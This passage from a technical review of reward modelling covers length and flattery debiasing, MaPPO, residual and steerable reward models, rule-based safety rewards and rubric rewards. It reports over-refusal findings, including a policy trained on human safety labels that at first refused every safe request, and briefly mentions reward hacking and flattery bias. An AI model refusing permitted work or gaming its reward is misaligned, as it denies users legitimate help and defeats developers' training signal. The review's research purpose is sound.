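The penalty pushes the gaps between winners' and losers' scores to be similar whether the winner is the longer or the shorter answer, because the method always subtracts the loser's vector from the winner's. It does not force long and short answers to have the same average score, so the model can still score longer answers higher if they should win 70% of the time.

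Using a yes-or-no label loses part of the advantage over correlation. A reward model that favours 200-token answers over both 100-token and 300-token ones can escape this penalty too, because longer and shorter winners then produce the same gaps. Li and colleagues chose the yes-or-no label because exact lengths were too hard to predict from the representation.

### Results for length, flattery and formatting

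To test length bias, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on Skywork's 80,000 preferences. The preferred answers in this dataset are shorter on average than the rejected ones, but the plain Bradley-Terry model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench. DIR reduced this to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared, but most of the correlation remained.

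The policy results are stronger. After PPO, the Llama policy trained against DIR averaged 66.2 on the nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for one trained against Skywork's own reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was also higher, at 19.7% compared with 13.2%. On Arena-Hard, its answers averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 for the starting model. About three quarters of its average benchmark gain over the starting model came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where its score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Policies trained against several other reward models also gained 15 points or more on TriviaQA, so much of that gain may reflect how the policy formats its answers.

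To test for a bias toward flattery, Li and colleagues inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." into one answer of many training pairs. In the hardest setting, 80% of pairs contained it, and it appeared in the winning answer 70% of the time. They then added the sentence to the losing answers in a test set. The plain model chose correctly 79.7% of the time and DIR 86.2%. The test can't reveal over-correction, because a reward model that penalized every agreement, even with a user who was right, would do very well on it. A fixed sentence is also easier to detect than an answer that agrees with a false claim in its own words.

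In the formatting experiment, a small amount of bad data was enough to create a bias. The researchers added pairs with false labels favouring bold text (0.7% of pairs) or lists (1.4%) to 71,600 ordinary comparisons. The plain model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, while DIR preferred them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time. DIR scored 6.5 to 8.7 points higher than the plain model in three of RewardBench's four categories and 5.3 points lower in the fourth.

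Deleting the biased pairs also removed the bias, but the resulting model scored 4 to 8 points below the plain model in every category. Removing 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled, should not lower accuracy that much. Differences between training runs or settings may therefore account for some of DIR's gains too.

Penalising flattery and length together weakened each correction. When 40% of pairs contained flattery, the flattery penalty alone raised accuracy on the altered test from 82.6% to 88.6%, but adding the length penalty lowered it to 84.4%. The model trained with both penalties still had the highest overall RM-Bench score, 70.0 compared with 67.3 for the plain model. Training with the length penalty took about a third longer than ordinary reward-model training.

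### When length is part of the answer

DIR's penalty can weaken a legitimate link between length and reward. Suppose a user asks which Apollo missions landed on the Moon. An answer that lists all six should score much higher than one that lists three, and it will be longer. For a question that needs one line, a shorter answer may win only because it is tidier, so the gap should be small. The correct score gap is therefore larger when the longer answer wins, and DIR's penalty narrows that difference. The label records which answer is longer but not whether the question needed a long answer. A developer could apply the penalty only to prompts where length should not matter, but some prompts would be misclassified.

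Li and colleagues did not separately test questions that need long answers. Their closest evidence comes from varying λ between 0.1 and 10. RewardBench accuracy was highest at λ = 1 and dropped markedly at λ = 10, which they call over-correction. RM-Bench gives a more detailed comparison, with the more elaborate style belonging to the wrong answer in hard pairs and the right answer in easy pairs.

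| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs (%) | Normal pairs (%) | Easy pairs (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 70.1 |
| 10 | 64.4 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 70.2 |

A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on hard and easy pairs, so some of the 88.9% on easy pairs came from style, though Li and colleagues describe the lower score there as a drawback of a strong penalty. At λ = 1, their recommended setting, the model still did worse than guessing on hard pairs. RM-Bench varies style independently of correctness, so it can't measure what the model loses when length is a real sign of quality. The drop on RewardBench suggests that it does lose something, but a penalty that strong may simply have interfered with learning the preferences. To find out, a developer can collect pairs in which the longer answer is better because it is more complete, and measure accuracy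 on them at each λ.

### Putting a prior score gap into DPO

A designer who already has a usable reward model can build its scores into training on preferences. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for DPO. Ordinary DPO uses maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable. *MaPPO* instead uses maximum a posteriori estimation, which maximises the product of that likelihood and a prior representing what the designer believed beforehand.

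Let r_w and r_l be the rewards that the model being trained gives to the winner and the loser. Let g be the prior score gap, which is the existing reward model's score for the winner minus its score for the loser, with both scores scaled so that g lies between 0 and 1. The derivation has three steps:

- Bradley-Terry likelihood: e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l))
- Prior: (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) / (e^(r_w) + e^(g × r_l))
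- Product: e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(g × r_l)) = σ(r_w − g × r_l)

As in DPO, the policy's own probabilities then replace the rewards. With A = β log(π/π_ref) for the winner and B for the loser, the loss is

−log σ(A − g × B)

At g = 1 this is ordinary DPO. Smaller values reduce the loser's part in the loss.

The prior is hard to defend as a statement of belief. With g below 1, it exceeds 1 whenever r_l is positive, although Lan and colleagues say that it always lies between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that other forms are possible and that this one gives a simple loss. In DPO, the prompt-only term in the reward cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. In MaPPO, a share of that term, 1 − g, remains, but the loss leaves it out, which amounts to fixing an arbitrary constant at zero. The method is easier to justify as a reweighted form of DPO, so its experiments matter more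 than its derivation.

Lan and colleagues describe two correct solutions to a problem about printing 200 pages. The existing reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91, so g is 0.04. If training has raised the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowered the loser's by 10, then with β at 0.1, A is 0.2 and B is −1.0. The table compares this pair with one that has the same probabilities but a prior gap of 0.9. The last two rows give the strength of the update on each answer's log-probability.

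| | Ordinary DPO | Prior gap 0.9 | Prior gap 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Push up on the winner | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Push down on the loser | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

MaPPO's training is close to DPO when the prior gap between the two answers is large, but when the gap is small, it mainly makes the winner more likely and almost stops suppressing the loser. This addresses a known fault of DPO, which can widen the probability gap between two good answers by making both less likely. On held-out pairs with prior gaps of 0.1 or less, DPO lowered the winner's probability in 78.2% of cases and MaPPO in 23.0%.

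MaPPO thus rests on the same premise as the ceilings on score gaps, but it takes its estimate from a reward model instead of from length or text similarity. A single wrong name can therefore still produce a large gap if the reward model penalizes it.

### MaPPO's gains and what they depend on

For each training prompt, Lan and colleagues sampled eight answers from the policy, scored them with a public reward model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They also took g from these scores. The AlpacaEval figures in the table are length-controlled.

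| Starting model | AlpacaEval, DPO (%) | AlpacaEval, MaPPO (%) | Arena-Hard, DPO (%) | Arena-Hard, MaPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

Most of these gains are well above the AlpacaEval standard errors of 1.0 to 1.7 points. Direct comparisons gave smaller differences. GPT-4.1 preferred MaPPO's answers to DPO's 52.7% to 53.7% of the time across four sizes of Qwen2.5, about two standard errors above an even split. People preferred MaPPO's answers more often, in 59.4% of 1,000 comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 points. The prompts for the human comparisons apparently came from the training set.

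The researchers also compared MaPPO with RPO, a method from Nvidia that trains the policy's score gap to match the external one. With the same data, reward model and starting policy (Qwen2.5-7B), RPO reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval and 46.2% on Arena-Hard, barely above DPO, so access to the prior scores doesn't by itself explain MaPPO's gain.

One simpler possibility is that reducing the push on the losing answer helps whatever the prior gap is, because it makes training more like imitating the best of eight answers. Lan and colleagues don't compare MaPPO with a version that uses the same g, such as 0.5, for every pair. Shuffling the gaps among the pairs would be an even better control, as it would be for the ceilings on score gaps.

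Lan and colleagues did test MaPPO with a poor prior, a reward model from near the bottom of the RewardBench ranking. MaPPO still beat iterative DPO, which generates new pairs as training proceeds, by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.5 for Llama-3-8B. But the same reward model chose the pairs, so the prior never contradicted the label, as it sometimes would with human labels. If the reward model scores the loser 0.3 higher, g is −0.3, and the loss falls as the policy makes the losing answer more likely. This would happen on a quarter of pairs if the reward model agreed with raters on 75% of them. Setting negative gaps to zero would prevent it, but Lan and colleagues assume that g is never negative and did not test what happens when it is.

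The scaling of the scores can also distort the prior. In the experiments with different reward models, a logistic function maps each raw score to between 0 and 1. Raw scores of 1 and −1 give a gap of 0.46. Adding 4 to both scores shrinks the gap to 0.04, although the two pairs are equivalent under Bradley-Terry training. The method adds no setting to tune, but a developer should still inspect the distribution of g before training.

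### Learning a correction to a given reward

A residual reward model keeps the existing reward fixed and learns only what to add to it:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction r′ to a prior reward r₀ for a robot taking action a in state s. The correction network also receives the value of r₀ as an input. Training uses the sum in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the network only has to correct the preferences that r₀ gets wrong. This is also maximum a posteriori estimation, with a prior distribution that treats large departures from r₀ as unlikely. In theory, this leads to a penalty on the square of r′, but Cao and colleagues instead use a function that keeps r′ between −1 and 1.

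All of Cao and colleagues' evidence comes from robotics. They tested three kinds of prior on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs per task. The priors were hand-written rewards (such as the distance from a robot's arm to an object), rewards written as code by GPT-5, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. With each kind of prior, the residual method learned faster than PEBBLE, an established method that learns the reward from preferences alone. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward inferred from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while keeping it fixed and learning a correction reached 100%. They also transferred policies from simulation to a physical robot arm, where the residual method's policies reached high success rates after fewer training steps than the baseline's.

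Cao and colleagues also tested wrong priors, including ones with their meaning reversed, and report that the method was robust to them. However, the limit on r′ restricts how large an error the method can correct. If the prior favours the worse of two actions by 2.5 points, the correction can change that difference by at most 2, so the worse action stays ahead by at least 0.5. The researchers rescale each prior to a standard deviation of 1, which makes such large errors less common.

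A developer of language models could do the same by freezing an old reward model and training a small network on new preferences. This seems most useful when the new preferences are few and the old model's faults are systematic, such as scoring long answers too highly. The robot experiments are weak evidence that it would work. Their hand-written priors measured physical distances that the policy couldn't change without moving the robot, whereas a language model can exploit an old reward model's errors simply by writing different text.

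### Learning the criterion from a few examples

The priors described so far are fixed before training ends. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that can adopt a new criterion after training. The developer puts a few example comparisons in the model's input, and the model judges a new pair by the preference they illustrate, without any change to its weights.

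Instead of a single preference probability, the model gives a distribution over the possible values of that probability. It computes two numbers for each answer, a utility u and a confidence s, and combines them into a mean and a concentration:

μ = σ(u_A − u_B)

τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1

Softplus is a smooth function that keeps each term positive. The result is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. Its mean, μ, is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and a higher τ makes the distribution narrower. At μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.16 if τ is 5 and 0.06 if τ is 50.

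The training loss is the average of −log z over this distribution, where z is the probability that the observed winner wins, plus a penalty for departing from a uniform prior. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the input, so more examples allow a more confident answer. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss has a single best solution with finite confidence. For λ = 1, it is

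μ = (N + 1) / (N + 2) and τ = N + 2

With one example, the best probability for the observed winner is 0.67, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.69. With 16 examples, the probability rises to 0.94 and the gap to 2.83. The plain loss does not limit the gap.

In the same calculation, the best τ depends on the number of examples, not on whether raters agree or the question is unfamiliar. With 16 examples and raters split 70 to 30 on the new pair, the best mean falls to 0.68, but the best τ is still 18. This limits how developers can use τ to decide when the model is unsure and they should lower the reward or send the answer to a person. A trained network may depart from this optimum, so a developer who wants to rely on τ would need to check first that low values go with more errors.

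Hong and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on Skywork preferences, with 1 to 16 examples per input. They report these results, which mostly concern the mean:

- Adding examples raised RM-Bench accuracy from 60.5% to 70.8%.
- On moral dilemmas, they reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model's preferences shifted in proportion. Its calibration error was lower than that of a language model acting as judge.
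- On two conflicting sets of safety preferences, more examples widened the range of trade-offs the model could reach by 4%, measured by the area under the best combinations.
- As a reward for training on mathematics, it led to accuracy more than 2.5 points higher than an exact answer checker did, and it also beat a conventional reward model.

The last result is surprising because the checker is always right about the final answer. A learned score can distinguish between two wrong solutions, which may give the policy more to learn from.

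The uniform prior favours neither answer, so it can't bias the model toward the wrong one, although it makes the model too cautious when a preference is nearly unanimous. Badly chosen examples are the greater risk. In the moral-dilemma test, the model followed reversed examples in proportion, so it will also follow mistaken ones. A developer can therefore change the criterion without retraining, but has to check the examples as carefully as training labels, since each of at most 16 examples has far more influence than one label among 80,000.

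## Writing prior knowledge as rules and rubrics

Example comparisons convey a criterion only indirectly. A developer who can state the criterion in writing can have a judge check each answer against it. OpenAI did this with a safety policy that covers whole classes of requests. Later methods use a separate rubric for each prompt.

### Turning a safety policy into a score

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a typical problem with human labels. Some of OpenAI's annotators, when ranking replies about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new labels, whereas a developer can edit a written rule. Their method has five steps:

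1. A policy assigns a response type to each kind of request. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, a message about wanting to self-harm gets a soft refusal with an empathetic apology, and a request to classify hateful text gets an ordinary answer.
2. The researchers write propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. There are 21, including that the answer contains a short apology and that it criticises the user.
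3. A judge assesses each proposition. The probabilities it gives to the tokens "yes" and "no" serve as an estimate of whether the proposition is true.
4. Rules for each response type sort answers into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. Multiplying the relevant proposition probabilities, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each class.
5. A weighted sum of all these probabilities is the rule reward, which the developer adds to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

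In symbols, with φ_i for each probability and w_i for its weight:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ_i w_i × φ_i

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each training prompt. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with disallowed content. The rules already rank these answers, so nobody has to compare them. For each pair, the loss is

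max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this hinge loss reaches zero once the better answer leads by 1 point. Each response type has at most 23 weights. Fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

### One refusal worked through

Suppose a user asks for malicious code disguised as a website. The policy might apologise briefly and refuse, refuse while calling the user a criminal, or write the code. A simplified calculation needs only four propositions and three classes. For the judgmental refusal, suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.95 that it apologises, 0.98 that it refuses, 0.90 that it is judgmental and 0.02 that it contains disallowed content. Before rescaling, the classes get:

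- Ideal: 0.95 × 0.98 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.091
- Unacceptable: 0.90 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.882
- Disallowed: 0.02

Rescaling gives 0.092, 0.888 and 0.020. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed. With those weights, the rule reward is 0.092 − 0.296 − 0.020 = −0.22. The table shows similar calculations for the other two answers, with invented helpfulness scores.

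| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule reward | Total | Total with weights five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 5.25 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.6 | −0.22 | 0.38 | −0.52 |
| Malicious code | 3.0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

With the original weights, the malicious code still scores highest, because the helpfulness model gives a complete answer a higher score. Weights five times as large rank the three answers correctly with gaps of more than 1, so the hinge loss is zero for every pair. Fitting adjusts each weight separately, but it solves the same problem, which is that the original weights are too small. In OpenAI's experiment, the hand-set weights produced refusals in the ideal style 2.9% of the time. Weights ten times as large raised this to 67.5%, and fitted weights raised it to 76.7%.

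### Safety and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. One was trained only for helpfulness, one also on human ratings of answers to safety prompts, and one with the rules. Members of the research team labelled the answers without knowing which policy had produced them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The last column comes from Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, which rated answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations.

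| Policy | No disallowed content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) | F1 | Rated safe by Llama Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 85.7 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| Rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.2 |

The rule-trained policy clearly beat the policy trained on human labels, by 5.4 F1 points with a standard error of about 1.5. Its 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only policy is within sampling error, but Llama Guard flagged far fewer unsafe answers from the rule-trained policy.

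F1 also treats the two kinds of failure as equally serious. The policy trained on human labels refused about five times as many safe requests, but it produced no disallowed content in the human evaluation. If safe and unsafe requests were equally common, it would be the better choice for a developer who considers an unsafe answer more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal.

The first version of the human-label baseline refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the safe prompts in its training data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer. The researchers added refusals to the data by hand and retrained, and the table shows the corrected version. Mu and colleagues take the first version's failure as evidence that instructions lose detail when annotators turn them into comparisons. It also means that a better-balanced set of human labels might have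 narrowed the gap.

Part of the safety gain came from elsewhere. The researchers also fine-tuned the rule-trained policy on the ideal answers from the synthetic data. Among smaller policies, 84.9% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers were free of disallowed content. Fine-tuning on the ideal answers and training on safety prompts raised this to 89.2% without the rule reward, and adding the reward raised it to 94.5%. (The appendix appears to swap the headings for safety and over-refusal, since only the reverse reading fits most of the main text.)

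### The labelled data

People labelled 518 answers for the rule-based method, and the researchers used these labels to improve the judge's prompts. The human baseline used about 23,500 ratings, four for each of 5,871 training prompts. When the researchers cut the human data to 518 answers, a smaller policy trained on it refused 28.5% of safe requests, while a rule-trained policy of the same size refused 6.3%. The two policies were about equally safe. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

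The figure of 518 doesn't include the detailed policy, the classifier to sort requests and the capable judge that a developer also needs. The largest judge assessed 93.6% of propositions correctly, but one trained with about 0.5% of its computing power assessed only 74.8% correctly, and models trained with weaker judges refused more safe requests. Sorting errors also matter, because a mislabelled prompt gets the wrong rules however accurate the judge is. People agreed with only 85% of the automatic labels that marked a prompt as safe to answer.

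### A separate rubric for each prompt

Fixed rules suit behaviour that should be the same across many requests, but a good answer to a medical question has to contain particular facts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write criteria for each prompt and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

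r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j × c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weights w_j are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Dividing by their sum makes rewards comparable across rubrics of different lengths. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same formula with grades from 0 to 4, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

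A rubric for the Apollo 11 question could have two essential criteria (the date of the landing and Michael Collins's name), one pitfall (the answer does not say that another astronaut stayed in orbit) and one optional criterion (it leaves out unrelated facts). The answer with the right date, Buzz Aldrin's name and a remark about the rocket meets only the date criterion, so it scores 1.0/3.2 = 0.31. An answer that gives only the date also meets the pitfall and optional criteria, so it scores 2.2/3.2 = 0.69. Because of the pitfall, a false name lowers the score more than a missing one.

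In the alternative version, a judge sees the whole list with its labels and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales. This version did best overall and doesn't require numerical weights, but the developer can't trace the reward to individual criteria.

The model that wrote the criteria also received a reference answer, which served as a substitute for an expert. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. In the reference answer, the full dose comes to 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended dose is about 150 over the first four hours, for safety. The rubric rates the formula and the smaller dose as essential, and the reason for caution as important. A mistake in the reference answer would also enter the reward through the rubric.

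When the reference contains little information, the model has to supply more of the rubric itself. For one chemistry prompt, the reference contains only the fact that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but the rubric has seven criteria. One of them requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a misspelling copied from the question.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts in each field. Compared with a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10, rubrics raised the score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

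A second experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. All three rubric rows use the whole-list rating.

| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9 |
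| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and using both adds 12. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method outperforms rating against a reference by 0.3 points. They call this difference significant but give no margin of error for it.

HealthBench also favours policies trained on rubrics, because the test uses rubrics. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the test answers. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent check, and the gain there was smaller. Its confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

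The choice of criteria mattered more than their importance labels. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as accuracy and concision, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In another test, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are poor at anticipating common mistakes. Inconsistent wording may be another reason. The formula assumes that good answers satisfy the pitfall criteria, but the instructions tell the model to begin each of these criteria with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The sample medical pitfall describes an answer that fails to mention the risk of overcorrection, so giving it a positive weight would reward that omission.

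### Writing criteria that a judge can check

"Gives accurate details about the landing and the crew" is a bad criterion for the Apollo question. It combines two requirements, so there is no correct yes-or-no verdict on an answer that gets the date right and the name wrong. It also leaves the judge to recall the facts. A better version is:

- States that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969.
- Names Michael Collins as the astronaut who stayed in orbit.
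- Fault, with a negative weight: says that Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit.

The guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, also call for each criterion to check one fact and include the expected answer. They forbid two criteria from grading the same information. The last two criteria above break that rule so that a wrong name scores lower than no name.

In *RubricBench* (2026), annotators write criteria before seeing any answers, so that they don't tailor the rubric to an answer they like. They include requirements that the prompt doesn't state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Penalties for known faults are different, because a developer has to read the policy's answers to find out what goes wrong. One solution is to write the requirements from the prompt alone and add the penalties later. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to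 write research reports, updates its rubrics during training.

In *PRBench* (2025), finance and legal experts wrote criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of them. As with marked errors, this agreement doesn't show that two experts would write similar rubrics on their own.

Model-written rubrics need more checking. In *C2* (2026), a blind review of 80 rubrics from Qwen3-8B found that 33.8% were ambiguous and 26.3% had irrelevant criteria. Training the model to write rubrics reduced these shares to 5.0% and 12.5%, but the share with overly strict criteria rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. To address some common faults, the instructions in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) require each criterion to come from a requirement of the task or a likely failure. Criteria can't reward length or polish unless the prompt asks for them. For questions with a definite answer,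 the model must not put its own guess at the answer into the rubric.

A judge can still misapply a sound criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) finds that judges sometimes give high scores when the required information is entirely missing from the answer. Developers can guard against this by requiring the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion and checking the quotation against the answer, as Text2Grad does with error spans. This check doesn't work for criteria about what an answer should leave out.

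### What laboratories report

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the use of rubrics for creative writing and other tasks without checkable answers. The model compares pairs of its own answers using three kinds of criteria:

- Core criteria cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone.
- Prescriptive rules forbid opening with praise for the user and explaining why the answer is good.
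- Staff write further criteria for particular kinds of instruction.

Some criteria can be mandatory, but the model can weigh the others against its own judgement. Moonshot also keeps training the model as a judge on problems with checkable answers, to improve its judgement on problems without them. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends rubric-based judging to coding and search agents, using several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking.

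*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) has DeepSeek's judge, DeepSeek-GRM, write part of its own rubric. The prompt lists general criteria and instructs the judge to add criteria and weights for the particular request before scoring. Kili Technology reports that DeepSeek-V4 replaced single-number reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to check, but still required data built with rubrics. Kili sells data-labelling services, so its account is weaker evidence than a laboratory's own report.

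These reports show that developers use rubrics in large training runs, but not how much the rubrics contribute, because none of the reports includes a comparable model trained without them.

### Easy to inspect, limited by foresight

The main argument for written criteria is that a developer can see why an answer scored badly and change the reward. At OpenAI, an improved prompt for one proposition immediately applied to every answer, while a change in labelling instructions could mean discarding human data or collecting it again. Either way, the developer has to retrain the policy. Judging can also be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which the judge cost about $12, with about 320 prompts and seven expert-written criteria per prompt.

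A developer can see which criterion an answer failed if the judge gives a separate verdict on each one, but not if it gives a single rating against the whole list. Published criteria may also differ from the ones the judge applies. Moonshot, for example, warns that its rules penalise hedging and may therefore make the model sound too certain, but neither of the two prescriptive rules it published mentions hedging. Either the published list is incomplete or the judge applies the rules more broadly than they are written.

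The main objection to rubrics is that they reward only what their writers thought of. Moonshot warns, for example, that criteria meant to produce clear answers can discourage justified doubt. The attribute list in Collins and colleagues' image experiment may have done worse than overall ratings for the same reason. Prompt-specific rubrics reduce the problem, but they still give no credit for a useful point that was not in the reference answer or added by the rubric's writer.

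OpenAI kept the general helpfulness model alongside the rules. When the researchers removed that model's score from safety prompts, a smaller policy still answered 91.3% of safe requests, down from 93.7%. But rules can describe a short refusal almost completely. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with tasks such as essay writing, where they suggest using rules for specific requirements and human preferences for qualities such as coherence.

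Developers can also extend a rubric using experts' comments on drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) used such comments to expand a rubric for research proposals from five criteria to nine. In five of six fields, a judge found that the revised rubrics covered more of an expert reference rubric than the originals did, and in the sixth they covered no less. The revised rubrics also had slightly more unnecessary criteria on average. This method can add criteria for faults that the original rubric missed if an expert has already noticed those faults in a draft.

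## Combining several scores into one reward

A judge that checks seven criteria, or a reward model with five aspect heads, returns several scores for each answer, but policy training needs a single reward. The rule for combining the scores determines which low scores an answer can offset with high scores on others.

### Fixed weights and unequal scales

A score's effect on the combined reward depends on both its weight and how much it varies across answers. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while relevance has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical difference between answers then changes the reward by 0.07 for accuracy and 0.3 for relevance, so relevance counts about four times as much despite its smaller weight. Dividing each score by its standard deviation over a sample of answers restores the intended ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. Fitting the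 weights to ranked answers, as OpenAI did for its safety rules, also accounts for differences in scale.

Scores from a single judge can also differ in scale. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion by the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They define a criterion's gain as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average on answers that don't. If "names Michael Collins" has a gain of 24 and "keeps a neutral tone" has a gain of 3, the first counts eight times as much even with equal weights. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

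Equalizing the gains made the ranking worse, even when the gains were measured with the true labels. The share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each prompt, they split the scores into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and clip every score to the range between the two medians. If the medians are −8 and 9, a score of 20 becomes 9. Clipping raised the two figures to 77.2% and 16.1%. They also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO, using three random seeds per method. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training with raw scores, and 52.2 after training with clipped scores.

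Clipping improved ranking less consistently with a stronger judge. On one test set, Qwen3.6-27B ranked 81.0% of groups correctly with clipping and 81.6% without it. These tests define the correct order by the number of criteria met, so they can't show whether important criteria should count for more.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Accuracy matters more in an answer about Apollo 11 than in a birthday poem. A gating network handles this by reading the prompt and producing a set of weights that add up to 1:

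r(x, y) = Σ_k g_k(x) × r_k(x, y)

Here r_k is one of the scores and g_k is its weight for prompt x. ArmoRM used this design in 2024 to combine scores for named aspects. Developers can train the gate, which outputs the weights, on ordinary preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of setting the weights by hand. The gate takes only the prompt as input, so the weights are the same for every answer being compared.

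Weights tailored to each prompt don't always help. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge wrote for each task with one fixed set. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by a point or less. A trained gate might choose better weights than the judge did.

Gating weights alone don't explain a combined score, because each component's contribution also depends on the score it gives. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.6 and scores the first answer 0.1 higher than the second, while another has a weight of 0.3 and scores it 1.0 lower. They contribute +0.06 and −0.30 to the score gap, so the component with the smaller weight determines which answer scores higher.

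Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Routing Weights* on a mixture-of-experts reward model. The model has 20 scoring heads, called experts, which learn from plain preferences, and a gate sets the weight of each expert. They selected the most representative answer pairs for each expert by its gating weight, by the gap between its scores for the two answers, or by the product of the weight and the gap. The table shows results for one model trained on Reddit preferences.

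| Pairs selected by | Expert agrees with the full model (%) | Removing the expert changes the choice (%) | Expert picks the preferred answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating weight | 77.9 | 8.3 | 64.2 |
| Score gap | 85.6 | 7.5 | 64.9 |
| Weight × gap | 93.4 | 7.9 | 78.9 |

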